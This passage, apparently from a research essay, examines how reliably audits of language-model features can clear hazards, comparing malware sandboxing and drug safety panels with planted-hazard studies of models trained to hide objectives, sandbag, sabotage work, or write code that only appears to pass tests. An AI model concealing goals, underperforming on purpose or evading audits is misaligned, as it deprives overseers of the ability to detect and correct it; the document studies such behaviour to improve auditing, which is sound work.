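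Running the program gets around the encryption, because the harmful part has to be decrypted before it can act. Analysts do this in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records the program's actions. In *Does Every Second Count?*, Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues (2021) ran 100,000 samples and found that 98 percent of the code blocks that executed did so in the first two minutes. But only between 10 and 40 percent of a program's code ran at all, so waiting longer would still have left most of it unobserved.

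What the analyst misses also depends on what counts as harm. Küchler and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment that ran malware samples for up to an hour. The first five minutes revealed 95 percent of the network protocols but only 23.6 percent of the addresses that the malware contacted. They also sent a harmless test program to security companies and online services. Of the 32 sandboxes that ran it, 23 ran it once, for between 30 seconds and four minutes.

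Some malware acts only on a certain date or after receiving a certain command. Selçuk and colleagues describe MineSweeper, a tool that explores different paths through a program, works out the condition for taking each one, and uses a solver to find an input that meets it. MineSweeper found the trigger in every piece of real malware its developers tested, in 2 to 28 minutes, but it isn't guaranteed to find the trigger in other malware.

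The audit of feature 8141 resembles a sandbox run, except that it tests 1,000 prompts instead of running a program for two minutes. A tool like MineSweeper would suit the audit better because it could in principle work out the conditions that lead to the hazard. This is easier for ordinary programs, whose conditions are explicit instructions, such as a comparison with a date. In a network, the conditions are spread over many weighted sums, and the software that can prove limits on those sums works only for small networks.

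### What researchers call "benign"

Malware researchers usually call a file benign if antivirus products don't flag it. Most rely on VirusTotal, a service that scans each file with about 70 products, which it calls engines. Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, reviewed 115 papers that used the service. In 50 of them, one engine's verdict was enough to call a file malicious. In 104 of the 115, the researchers used one set of scan results and ignored the possibility that the verdicts would change.

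Newer datasets allow time for that. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 3.2 million files, counts a file as benign only if no engine flags it in a scan at least 30 days after its first submission. It counts a file as malicious if at least five unrelated engines flag it, and leaves out the files in between. The number of engines required for a malicious label is a matter of judgment. *LAMDA* (2025), a collection of Android apps, requires four, and *Mitigating the Impact of Malware Evolution on API Sequence-based Windows Malware Detector* (2024) requires ten.

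Rescanning files later can reveal malware that every engine missed at first. Joyce and colleagues found 6,315 files that no engine flagged initially but that enough engines flagged later for the files to be labeled malicious. The count shows that thousands of malicious files can go undetected by every engine on the first day, but calculating a miss rate would also require the total number of malicious files submitted in the same period.

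Thirty days isn't always enough either. *MALET & Katalina* (Attigah and Igbe, 2026), a study of macOS malware, describes a file associated with the Lazarus Group, a hacking group linked to North Korea. The file appeared on VirusTotal in September 2023, but no engine flagged it until December 17, 2024, a week after Apple revoked the certificate behind its digital signature.

Attigah and Igbe do not treat undetected files as benign by default. Of 44,457 macOS files with no detections, they mark 25,835 as "high-confidence benign". They first exclude files with revoked certificates or developers linked to abuse. They then require a positive reason to trust each remaining file, such as a trusted publisher, or a valid signature together with notarization, Apple's automated security check. They treat the mark as a sign of trust, not as proof. Notarization can miss malware. One password stealer passed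 it in July 2025, and 19 detection engines had flagged the file by late September.

They also compared the internal structure of undetected files with that of known malware, and found 2,890 undetected files with the same structural fingerprint as a malicious one. Shared structure doesn't prove that each of these files is harmful, but it is hard to see how one of them could be harmless. Two copies of a fake perfume shop app had the same components and contacted the same server, and differed only in the type of processor they were built for. Fourteen engines flagged one copy, but none flagged the other.

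The verdicts of individual engines may never settle. Zhu and colleagues had 65 engines scan 14,423 new files every day for more than a year. From day 50 to the end, only 9.37 percent of the files had no change in any engine's verdict. More than half of the changes reversed the next day. Requiring agreement from a set number of engines, anywhere from 2 to 39, gave much more stable labels. But a stable label can still be wrong. Zhu and colleagues also found groups of engines whose verdicts were nearly identical, so ten matching verdicts may represent far fewer than ten independent assessments.

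When Zhu and colleagues scrambled the code of harmless programs to make it hard to read, as some companies do to protect their software, several antivirus engines flagged the programs. An auditor who treated every unlabeled feature as suspicious would make the same mistake of taking obscurity as evidence of harm. Based on Kim and colleagues' figures, this could mean flagging nearly half of the features in a dictionary.

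Error rates also change over time. *Maat* (2020) found that the accuracy of rules based on a fixed number of engines fluctuated within four months, so researchers can't keep using the same number. In *LAMDA*, a detector missed 1.7 percent of the malware from the period it was trained on, but an average of 64 percent from the years furthest after it. A miss rate depends on both the method and the cases it is applied to, so an auditor who measured one on last year's model would have to measure it again on this year's.

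### Off-target panels for new drugs

A drug usually has an intended target, such as one protein, but it may also act on other proteins, called off-targets. Companies screen candidate drugs against a panel of off-targets with known links to side effects, ideally before animal testing. In 2012, Bowes and colleagues described a panel of 44 targets that many companies adopted. *The Missing Enzymes*, a review of such panels, calls this panel the first systematic effort to identify the most important targets for early screening.

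*In Vitro Characterization of a Biaryl Amide Anti-virulence Compound Targeting Candida albicans* reports a test of a possible treatment for a fungal infection against 44 targets at 10 micromolar, a higher concentration than the compound needs to work. The compound blocked at least half of the activity of 2 targets, or 4.5 percent of them. By convention, a compound that does this to fewer than 5 percent of the targets at this concentration counts as "selective", so this one qualifies.

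Calling a compound "selective" is a weaker claim than calling it "safe", because selectivity is judged against a fixed list of targets, with a fixed cutoff and at a stated concentration. The label also doesn't show which 2 targets the compound hit, and one serious off-target could matter more than several minor ones.

The list covers a small part of the possible hazards. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safetyome and specialized panels for over 3,000 phenotypes*, report that panels now typically contain 70 to 200 targets. Using nine databases of human genetics and drug effects, they found 11,713 proteins linked to harm in 22 organ systems. A panel of 200 would cover less than 2 percent of them. They propose a core panel of 500, chosen partly by where in the body each protein is active and partly by how similar it is in test animals.

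Companies choose targets mostly from the literature, past results, their own experience and what is easy to test. *The Missing Enzymes* concludes that panels neglect most enzymes outside one large family, the kinases, although these are the largest class of targets for approved drugs. Studies kept testing the same six of them, probably because so many companies had copied the 44-target panel. A list of hazard directions could develop a similar blind spot if auditors reused one published list.

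A hit on a panel doesn't prove harm either. Liu and colleagues note that blocking a protein may have no visible effect because other genes or pathways do the same job, just as one feature can stand in for another after an ablation. Even a complete panel would miss some adverse reactions, since *A proteomic platform to identify off-target proteins associated with therapeutic modalities* puts the share related to a drug's effects on its targets and off-targets at about 75 percent. Regulators therefore use panels as one piece of evidence among several, as in the cancer risk guideline discussed in *Developing a pragmatic consensus procedure supporting the ICH S1B(R1) weight of evidence*.

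### Clearing an impurity without a laboratory test

In one narrow case, drug regulators accept a finding of no danger as grounds for treating something as safe. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) writes guidelines that regulators in the United States, the European Union, Japan and elsewhere adopt. Its M7 guideline covers traces of other chemicals left in a drug (impurities) that might cause cancer by damaging DNA.

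Under M7, a company can clear an impurity with two computer predictions of whether it would cause mutations in bacteria. One applies expert-written rules about dangerous chemical structures, and the other uses a statistical model fitted to past test results. If neither finds a structural alert, meaning a chemical group associated with mutations, the company can treat the impurity as having no mutagenic concern without a laboratory test.

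This works because M7 addresses only one kind of harm, and a standard laboratory test for it, the bacterial mutation test, has results for thousands of chemicals. Developers can compare their predictions with those results and measure how many mutagens they miss.

Requiring two methods also reduces misses, as long as the methods make different mistakes. Suppose each misses 20 percent of mutagens. If their errors are independent, together they miss only 4 percent, but if they always fail on the same chemicals, they still miss 20 percent. This is why M7 calls for complementary methods, and why adding a nearly identical antivirus engine helps little. An auditor who used both a cosine screen and a label would still pass feature 8141, because both methods concern what the feature represents and not what it does.

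When a prediction raises an alert, the company can run the bacterial test, remove the impurity or limit how much of it patients receive. For lifelong treatment, the limit is 1.5 micrograms a day. ICH chose this amount so that the estimated extra lifetime risk of cancer is at most one in 100,000, using a cautious extrapolation from animal studies at much higher doses. Shorter treatments can have higher limits, up to 120 micrograms a day for a month or less. A few unusually potent groups of impurities, such as nitrosamines, need stricter limits.

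The exposure limit lets a company accept a suspicious impurity without knowing whether it is harmful, because the limit is so low that even a fairly potent carcinogen would add only a tiny risk. Impurities cleared by the two predictions still fall under the ordinary limits, so patients usually receive only small amounts of an impurity that was wrongly cleared.

### A margin for effects on the heart

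Some drugs lengthen the QT interval, the time the heart's lower chambers take to contract and recover, which doctors measure on an electrocardiogram. A longer interval can lead to a dangerous heart rhythm. This rhythm is too rare to appear in most drug trials, so regulators look at the interval instead.

ICH's E14 guideline, from 2005, describes a dedicated study of a drug's effect on the QT interval. Volunteers, usually healthy, take the drug at normal and higher doses, and researchers compare the change in their QT interval with the change under a placebo. The result is negative if the upper end of a one-sided 95 percent confidence interval for the largest average effect is below 10 milliseconds. The guideline's level of concern is an average effect of about 5 milliseconds, because drugs below that level don't appear to cause the dangerous heart rhythm.

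This works like a one-sided equivalence test and puts the burden of proof on the company. Suppose the largest average effect is 3 milliseconds. With a standard error of 2 milliseconds, the upper limit is 3 + 1.645 × 2, or about 6.3, and the drug passes. With a standard error of 5, the upper limit is about 11.2 and the drug fails, although the estimated effect is the same. A small or careless study therefore makes a drug harder to clear, whereas a small sample makes it easier for an auditor to report "no significant effect."

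The study also normally includes a drug known to lengthen the interval by about 5 milliseconds. If the researchers can't detect that effect, their negative result for the new drug doesn't count. An audit can do the same with a feature whose effect is already known.

The 10-millisecond margin is harder to copy because it depends on experience with earlier drugs that connects a measurable change to a rare harm. Auditors have no similar evidence for network features. For example, they don't know how much a feature can raise the probability of an insecure line of code before insecure programs become common. Even after a negative E14 study, doctors still make routine heart recordings in later trials.

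### The BIA 10-2474 trial

In January 2016, participants were harmed in a trial of BIA 10-2474 in Rennes, France, after the drug had passed earlier tests. The drug blocked an enzyme called FAAH, which breaks down some of the body's own cannabis-like molecules. The Portuguese company Bial had developed the drug for conditions such as pain and anxiety. Other companies were already testing drugs with the same target, and *FAAH inhibitors in the limelight, but regrettably* lists five of the most advanced.

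Researchers tested BIA 10-2474 in mice, rats, dogs and monkeys before the human trial. *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition*, a review of drugs of this type, reports that several animals died in tests to find the highest tolerable dose. Some animals lost coordination or became weak at doses below the toxic ones. Animal deaths are not unusual in tests at doses this high, and the trial went ahead.

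The first volunteers took single doses of up to 100 milligrams, and others took up to 20 milligrams a day for ten days, without serious harm. The next group took 50 milligrams a day. After several days some of them developed severe neurological symptoms, and one died. Earlier volunteers had tolerated single doses twice that size, but the trial had not yet tested repeated doses of 50 milligrams.

Other companies halted their trials of FAAH inhibitors. According to *Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*, US and European regulators investigated for nearly 18 months and attributed the harm to off-target toxicity specific to BIA 10-2474. Hundreds of people had taken other FAAH inhibitors without similar effects. *Alcohol-Endocannabinoid Interactions* describes later work that found substantial off-targets unique to this drug, which probably caused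 the metabolic disruption and cell death.

In laboratory work published in 2017, BIA 10-2474 blocked several lipases (enzymes that break down fats) that a competing FAAH inhibitor did not, and it disturbed the balance of fats in human nerve cells. The usual 44-target panel would probably not have revealed this, because it contains few enzymes and none of these lipases. Researchers identified the blocked lipases with a method that measures a drug's effect on a whole family of enzymes at once, rather than on a short list chosen in advance.

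The description "FAAH inhibitor" was correct, and other drugs that fit it had been safe, but the description left out the effect that caused the harm. A correct label for feature 8141, or evidence that features with similar labels are harmless, could mislead an auditor in the same way.

### Which of these safeguards exist for features?

The clearances that regulators accept depend on a declared list of harms, a measured miss rate, a limit on exposure and monitoring afterwards. Strength in one of these can make up for weakness in another. Under M7, regulators can tolerate some wrong predictions because exposure is low. Under E14, they can accept a substitute measurement because doctors continue to monitor patients' hearts.

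An auditor can already list the harms to check for. The audit of feature 8141 names one, and a tester can examine a program for it. But such a list describes outputs, whereas M7's alerts describe properties of the chemical itself that predict the harm. Nobody has a comparable list of properties for features, because the same feature can be harmless in a parish register and harmful in a deployment script.

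Miss rates have been measured only for parts of the work. Droste and colleagues, for example, give figures for cosine screens, but these concern effects on other features. Auditors have no equivalent for harmful outputs of the thousands of chemicals with known test results, so they have to create known cases by planting hazards in a model. The results may not carry over to hazards that arose on their own.

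The comparison with drug testing is weakest on exposure. A doctor controls the dose of a drug, but how often feature 8141 fires depends on what users type. Suppose the coding assistant processes 200 billion tokens a day. If the feature fired harmfully once in every 200 million tokens, the assistant would write about 1,000 insecure programs a day.

A developer could cap the feature's strength with software that reduces any value above a set maximum. This is the closest equivalent to a maximum dose, and it might help with a feature that causes harm only at unusual strengths. It would not help with feature 8141, which causes harm at ordinary strength. M7's limit makes sense because a smaller amount of a carcinogen is assumed to carry a smaller risk, but harm from a combination of features may not follow that pattern.

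The developer could also remove the feature, but an unlabeled feature may have useful effects that nobody knows about. In Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, a harmful-topics feature contributed to a refusal. Limiting the product would be more reliable. The developer could stop the assistant from writing deployment scripts, or have separate software reject any network program that lacks the security check. Either measure reduces the harm whether it comes from feature 8141 or elsewhere, and neither requires the auditor to understand the feature.

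Monitoring a model after release is possible, and in some ways easier than monitoring a drug. A developer can run the dictionary on a sample of real use and record when a feature fires. It can also release the model to a small group first, as drug trials do. If that group used 2 billion tokens, the auditor could expect about ten insecure programs and would almost certainly find at least one, but only if someone inspected the programs. An insecure program is easier to overlook than a sick volunteer because it runs normally until an intruder finds it, so waiting for complaints would miss the problem.

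Monitoring also requires someone who can act on a warning. Apple can revoke a developer's certificate. Among 857 revoked certificates linked to malware, Attigah and Igbe found that the median time from issue to revocation was one day, but a tenth took more than 576 days. A company can withdraw a model within hours if the model runs only on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

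Unlike a patient, a network can be copied, so an auditor can run the same model on millions of prompts, change one feature at a time and repeat any test exactly, with no risk to anyone. However, developers often retrain their models, whereas a drug's molecule stays the same after approval. After an update, the direction that once represented feature 8141 may fire on different inputs or lead to different outputs, so any clearance has to name the version of the model it covers.

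## How often do audits find a hazard that was planted?

Auditors of language models have to plant hazards to measure how many they miss. In a planted-hazard test, researchers train a hidden behavior into a model and give it to auditors who don't know what the behavior is. The share of planted behaviors that the auditors find is an estimate of the audit's sensitivity. If the sensitivity is low, a clean result is weak evidence that a model has no hazards.

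### What a clean result is worth

Suppose one model in 100 contains a hazard, and an audit raises a false alarm on 5 percent of harmless models. Of 10,000 models, 100 are hazardous and 9,900 are harmless, and the audit passes 9,405 of the harmless ones. If it detects 80 percent of the hazardous models, it also passes the other 20, and the chance that a model with a clean result is hazardous is 20 out of 9,425, or about 0.2 percent. If it detects 20 percent, it passes 80 hazardous models, and the chance is 80 out of 9,485, or about 0.8 percent.

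This is an application of Bayes' theorem, which has a simple form when probabilities are written as odds:

odds of a hazard after a clean result = odds before × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ (1 − false alarm rate)

| Sensitivity | Chance of a hazard after a clean result | Chance of a hazard after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.21% | 13.9% |
| 50% | 0.53% | 9.2% |
| 20% | 0.84% | 3.9% |
| 5% | 1.00% | 1.0% |
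| 0% | 1.05% | 0% |

When the sensitivity equals the false alarm rate, the audit is useless, because the chance of a hazard stays at 1 percent whatever the result. With a sensitivity of zero, a clean result makes a hazard slightly more likely, because the alarms remove only harmless models from the group that passes.

The same calculation applies to tests of a single feature. The auditor of feature 8141 used no prompts with a disordered change log, so the tests had no sensitivity to the feature's actual hazard, regardless of how many other hazards they would have caught.

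### Three of four teams, and then the machines

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in its reward model, the program that scores answers during training in place of human raters, and to conceal that objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The teams' techniques included dictionaries, and the features active in the model helped them find the objective.

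Three of the four teams found the planted hazard, a sensitivity of 75 percent, but with so few teams the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 19 to 99 percent. All four examined the same model, so the result describes how much auditors vary on one hazard but doesn't show how they would do on others.

An AI agent can play the game repeatedly because, unlike a person, it can start each round without knowing the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent with chat, interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data found the same hidden objective in 13 percent of runs. It tended to fixate on its early guesses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 percent. If runs succeeded independently, only four would be needed for a 43 percent chance of at least one success, so either the agents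 tended to miss the same things or the pooling step discarded some correct answers.

Winning depended on interpretability tools and searching the training data, and an outside auditor may have access to neither. The 13 and 42 percent figures may also be too high, because the researchers developed and tested the agents on the same model.

A different Anthropic agent, which holds hundreds of probing conversations at once, found 7 of 10 planted behaviors, though a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced. A commenter on the announcement said the missed behaviors included sandbagging on research (deliberately doing it badly) and writing code that only appears to pass its tests. If so, the agent's average sensitivity was 70 percent, but its sensitivity to some of the more dangerous behaviors was near zero.

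### Audits with harmless models in the mix

None of these results gives a false alarm rate for the whole audit, because measuring one requires harmless models that the auditors might wrongly flag. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included some in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two harmless versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts per model. A researcher who did not know which models were harmless then had two hours to read the agent's reports and any suspicious transcripts.

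The researcher judged all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97 percent for each of the three saboteurs and below 50 percent for both harmless models. On their own, the agent's summary reports and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The agent had nearly always flagged the incriminating transcripts individually, but its averages hid them among thousands of others, many of which showed milder misbehavior. An auditor who reported only the average hazard rate over a feature's firings could miss a rare harmful firing in the same way.

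The audit caught all three saboteurs, but they made no attempt to hide, which is why Treutlein and colleagues call them overt. Three is also a small sample. A test that detects only 37 percent of saboteurs would still catch all three about 5 percent of the time, so the result doesn't rule out a sensitivity that low at the usual 95 percent confidence level. With that sensitivity and a 5 percent false alarm rate, a clean result would lower the chance of a hazard only from 1 percent to about 0.7 percent.

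Auditors did much worse against models built to fool them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on tests. The team flagged all three harmless models and cleared one of the sandbaggers. When allowed to train the models, it caught the sandbagger it had missed and cleared one harmless model, but became less confident that the other sandbagger was underperforming on purpose, so it classified only two of the five correctly.

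If those final rates were typical, with half of the hazards caught and two-thirds of the harmless models flagged, a clean result would raise the chance of a hazard from 1 to 1.5 percent. Taylor and colleagues caution that their sample is too small to estimate such rates. Some of the false alarms are relevant to unlabeled features because the auditors often took strangeness as a sign of sandbagging. The team building the models had given two of the harmless ones strange habits, such as switching languages while reasoning.

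### Where dictionaries helped, and where they didn't

*AuditBench* has a much larger sample. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviors in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behavior in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, which gave 56 models. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right.

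The investigator succeeded 35.5 percent of the time with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent without access to the model's internals. It used a second model to write many varied openings of raw text for the target to continue outside the chat format, where a model may reveal things it has learned to hide. Dictionaries helped little on any type of model. Steering the model toward honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3 percent, partly because the steered models reported faults they did not have, which gave the investigator false leads.

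The one clear exception for dictionaries involved models that had learned to be skeptical of AI regulation when a user discussed a specific law. On one of these models, the investigator found the behavior in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a dictionary, whose active features concerned AI governance and criticism of government. Three other tools did better, succeeding in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. In another case, the dictionary showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, a strong hint that the model was cheating on coding tests, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed it.

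We can learn little about unlabeled features from these results, because the investigator never saw any. The tool listed the strongest features on 50 prompts by their labels. It then discarded features with labels about low-level patterns or syntax, and whole tokens where the remaining features had no common theme. It would probably have discarded feature 8141, which has the weak label "entries in tables", in the first of these steps. Removing such features made sense, since incoherent sets are mostly noise, but as a result nobody measured what an auditor could learn from them. The dictionary also came from the original Llama model, so a behavior planted afterwards may have had no feature of its own.

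The 58 percent is not quite a sensitivity as used in Bayes' theorem, because the investigator had to make ten guesses even if it had found nothing. A real auditor would have to work out which of the ten was right, or decide that none was. The test also gives no false alarm rate, because every model had a planted behavior.

The way researchers planted the behavior affected the investigator's success rate more than most of the tools did. Averaged over tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3 percent of the time on the easiest type of model and 22.2 percent on the hardest. On the hardest type, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

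### Picking features by comparing models

In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) propose that an auditor could look only at the features that set one model apart from others, instead of reading thousands. Their atlas is a dictionary of 65,536 features that several models share. On a given piece of text, a feature has the same strength in every model, but it has a separate direction in each. Researchers label the features once and reuse the labels for every new model.

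Wu and Che used five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained one atlas on four of them, holding out Mistral, and then trained another, holding out Qwen. Auditing a held-out model takes four steps.

1. Run the four reference models on ordinary text and use the atlas to compute the feature strengths z.
2. Run the new model on the same text, record its activations h, and fit a matrix D so that Dz comes as close as possible to h. The atlas itself stays fixed.
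3. Subtract to get the residual r = h − Dz, the part of the new model's activation that the shared features do not reproduce.
4. Train a second, smaller dictionary on r.

The features in the second dictionary start without labels because nobody has studied them in the reference models. Each needs its own explanation and tests. The method therefore sorts features by whether other models share them, which an auditor can do without labels.

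As a test, Wu and Che trained three hidden objectives into each held-out model: promoting an invented dessert brand called Lunaria Mousse, arguing for Ptolemy's epicycles (the ancient theory that planets move on circles upon circles), and inserting praise of the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They collected answers to prompts that bring out the objective and to control prompts that don't. They trained the second dictionary on the residuals from both sets, then ranked its 4,096 features by how much more strongly each fired on the first set than on the controls. A feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs (two models, each with three random starting points). For the dessert brand, the text that activated the feature most strongly included "Consider Lunaria Mousse".

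On Mistral, Wu and Che compared this method with two standard ones. The best feature for the objective ranked 12th on average in an ordinary dictionary trained only on the altered model. It ranked 9th in a crosscoder, a dictionary trained on two models at once to separate the features they share from those found in only one. An auditor with time to read the top 20 features would usually have found the objective with any of the three methods. Wu and Che did not run this comparison on Qwen.

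The ranking also depended on knowing what to look for. The researchers chose prompts that they knew would bring out the objective, and in one case the answers to those prompts supplied 9,991 of the second dictionary's 17,056 training tokens. An auditor who doesn't know the hazard can't choose prompts this way. When Wu and Che trained second dictionaries on ordinary web text, 2,939 features were in use for Mistral and 6,723 for Qwen, with no planted objective to sort them by.

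Pushing the activations against the six highest-ranked features cut the rate of the planted behavior from 100 percent to zero, while the rate on control prompts stayed at zero. The control result is weaker than it sounds, because the rate was already zero and could not fall. Wu and Che say that such interventions can make answers generic, and they treat the test as a diagnosis rather than a repair.

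An auditor also can't treat the shared features as safe. If all of the reference models share a bad behavior, the atlas classifies it as normal. Feature 8141 might well be shared, since any model trained on enough tables could learn to detect an out-of-order date. The coding assistant differs in how its later layers use this information.

Comparison methods can be tuned to miss fewer features, but they then raise more false alarms. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a modified crosscoder that recovered more of the features exclusive to one model in artificial data, but also flagged more features wrongly. The paper argues that this is a good tradeoff for safety audits. Suppose a change raises sensitivity from 60 to 80 percent and the false alarm rate from 5 to 20 percent. If a feature has a 1 percent chance of being a hazard, Bayes' theorem implies that a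 clean result lowers that chance to 0.25 percent instead of 0.42 percent. But among 10,000 such features, the auditor would have to investigate 1,980 false alarms instead of 495.

### Are planted hazards like real ones?

Wu and Che planted odd but harmless topics with distinctive words, such as the name of an invented dessert, and a feature that fires on such a name is easy to label. The exemplars of feature 8141, however, are timetables and parish registers, and nothing in them points to a missing security check. Ranking the dessert feature first is evidence that the method finds a new topic, but much weaker evidence that it would find a new use for ordinary information. Wu and Che acknowledge that their evidence comes from synthetic objectives, not a naturally arising one.

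Planting a hazard can also make it easier to find. Researchers usually add the behavior by briefly training the model on a narrow set of examples, which can leave a recognizable trace throughout the model. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *The Model Organism Lottery*. A model organism is a model that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study it. The team planted three harmless quirks, such as a fondness for Italian food, in two small models using seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

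The team then tried several tools, including activation oracles. With the oracles, an AI investigator found the quirk 41.1 percent of the time on average. The rate was 16.3 percent when fresh models learned the quirk by imitating the first models' answers. It was 10.8 percent when the team worked the quirk into the model's original training data instead of adding a separate stage, which is closer to how a real flaw might arise. If these rates were sensitivities and the false alarm rate were 5 percent, a clean result would lower a 1 percent chance of a hazard to about 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9 percent, respectively. Dictionaries gave so little usable signal that the team left them out of the main results.

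The best results in this study came from comparing the altered model with its original. Szablewski and colleagues note that many leading commercial models have no natural counterpart for this comparison. Wu and Che's atlas partly addresses this problem by using a panel of other companies' models, but nobody has shown that it finds hazards planted by the less conspicuous methods.

Planting can also make the estimate too low. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, examined 80 published models with planted decision rules and found that planting had reduced the quality of their general conversation to about 86 percent of the original model's. When the researchers planted the same rules with a gentler method, the models recovered much of their ability. One tool, which translates activations into the words they favor, tended to help more in finding the rule when a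 model had recovered more of its abilities. Some published models may therefore have made this tool look worse than it is.

The few tests on natural behavior have had discouraging results. Three tools that had all done well in planted-hazard tests failed to help Karvonen and colleagues predict the effects of prompt edits. The tools improved some predictions, for instance by revealing that a model had memorized something, but misleading or missing evidence cancelled the gains. The study tested prediction rather than hazard detection, so it doesn't give a sensitivity. It is still evidence against assuming that success rates on planted behaviors carry over to natural ones.

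An auditor can put this doubt into the calculation. Suppose an audit finds 80 percent of planted hazards but only 5 percent of hazards like feature 8141's, which is no better than its false alarm rate. If one real hazard in four resembles the planted ones, the overall sensitivity is

0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 5% ≈ 24%

and a clean result lowers the chance of a hazard from 1 percent to 0.8 percent, not to 0.2 percent. Planted-hazard tests can measure the 80 percent. The one in four is a guess, because nobody has a representative collection of hazards that arose in ordinary training.

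The auditor can narrow the gap by planting hazards of the kind in question. For feature 8141, the auditor would train several copies of the coding assistant to leave out a security check under some innocuous condition, such as a particular order of log entries, with the training examples spread thinly through ordinary coding data. Another team would then audit these copies, mixed with unaltered copies and copies that have harmless quirks. The audit report could give the sensitivity for each kind of hazard and the number of models used to estimate it.

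## Can every feature in a dictionary be cleared?

A planted-hazard test measures how well auditors search a model. A more ambitious plan is to list every feature in the model, check each one, and declare the model safe if all of them pass. Auditors would then inspect feature 8141 even if none of the audit's prompts revealed the problem.

### Enumerative safety

Anthropic researchers proposed this idea in 2022, in a study of superposition in small networks. It later became known as enumerative safety, the term used in *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024).

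Checking every feature is attractive because a list of features is finite, while the possible inputs are practically endless. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) writes that people want to be able to claim that a model will never lie, but machine learning usually measures average performance on a known range of inputs. Checking a complete set of features might cover all of the model's behavior. Olah calls the idea "vague, highly speculative".

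An auditor can't check every feature in a layer by checking each neuron, because under superposition a layer represents more features than it has neurons. A model can also represent deception without deceiving anyone, so "Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) suggested trying to show that a model's deception features play no part in certain computations, rather than that it has no such features.

The plan also needs a rule for unlabeled features. *Securing the Future of GenAI* describes a version in which one feature with unknown behavior is enough to call a model unsafe. Nearly half of the features in Kim and colleagues' dictionary had no coherent pattern, so probably no current language model would pass under that rule. The opposite rule, which treats a feature as safe until someone finds a problem, would clear feature 8141.

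In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call enumerative safety exciting but "likely unachievable with current techniques". Researchers would have to interpret every feature accurately and be confident that they had missed none, and Shah and colleagues rate the confidence that dictionaries provide as low.

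They also argue that a dictionary trained on all of the model's training text could in principle find every concept, as long as the model stores its concepts as directions. The model would not have learned a sophisticated concept unless that concept helped it with some of the text.

### One miss is enough

Suppose a dictionary has a million features, 1,000 of them hazardous, and the auditor's screen catches 99 percent of the hazardous ones and raises no false alarms. The auditor then clears 999,010 features, including ten hazardous ones, so 99.999 percent of the clearances are correct. A reviewer who rechecked 1,000 cleared features at random would have a 99 percent chance of finding no mistake, but it would still be false to claim that none of the cleared features is hazardous. If each of the ten did as much harm as feature 8141, the coding assistant would write about 10,000 insecure programs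 a day.

The claim about the whole dictionary depends heavily on the number of hazardous features, which is unknown in practice. The table keeps the screen at 99 percent and assumes that the screen misses each hazard independently.

| Hazardous features in a million | Expected number that pass | Share of clearances that are correct | Chance that none passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 99.999999% | 99% |
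| 10 | 0.1 | 99.99999% | 90% |
| 100 | 1 | 99.9999% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 99.999% | 0.004% |

If a dictionary has 1,000 hazardous features, a screen must miss no more than about one in 20,000 to have a 95 percent chance of catching them all. By the rule of three, an auditor would have to plant about 60,000 hazards and catch every one to show that the miss rate is that low, whereas *AuditBench*, one of the larger studies of this kind, planted 14 behaviors.

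A screen's misses are unlikely to be independent, because it may never catch a whole kind of hazard, such as features that represent harmless content but have harmful effects. Even a perfect check of each feature on its own would miss harm that requires two features together.

Screening could still be worth the effort. Cutting the number of hazardous features from 1,000 to ten would remove most of the danger if the features were about equally harmful. But the auditor could claim only that the danger is lower.

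At ten minutes per feature, one person would also need about 80 years of full-time work to check a million. Olah hopes that features belong to families, such as a family with one feature for each combination of a word and a language, so that people can understand many at once. But an auditor who cleared whole families could easily clear feature 8141 along with harmless features for the order of items in a list. AI systems could read the features instead, but Olah doubts whether people should trust one AI system to audit another, since both might fail in related ways.

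### What the list leaves out

Clearing every feature in a dictionary does not clear the whole model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that researchers choose a dictionary's size, which is distinct from the unknown number of features in the model.

Some of what a dictionary misses ends up in the reconstruction error. For the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, this error is at most 35 percent of the variance. At that limit, the error on a typical token could contain 35 mutually perpendicular contributions that are not on the auditor's list, each a tenth as long as the activation (measured from the average activation).

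The error comes partly from missing features, but Shah and colleagues note that it can also come from concepts that the dictionary learned incorrectly. The penalty that keeps most features inactive also leads some dictionaries to understate the strength of the features they do have. An auditor therefore can't tell from the size of the error how much is missing. Shah and colleagues consider it vital to fix these problems, or at least to put a limit on their effects, before drawing high-confidence conclusions.

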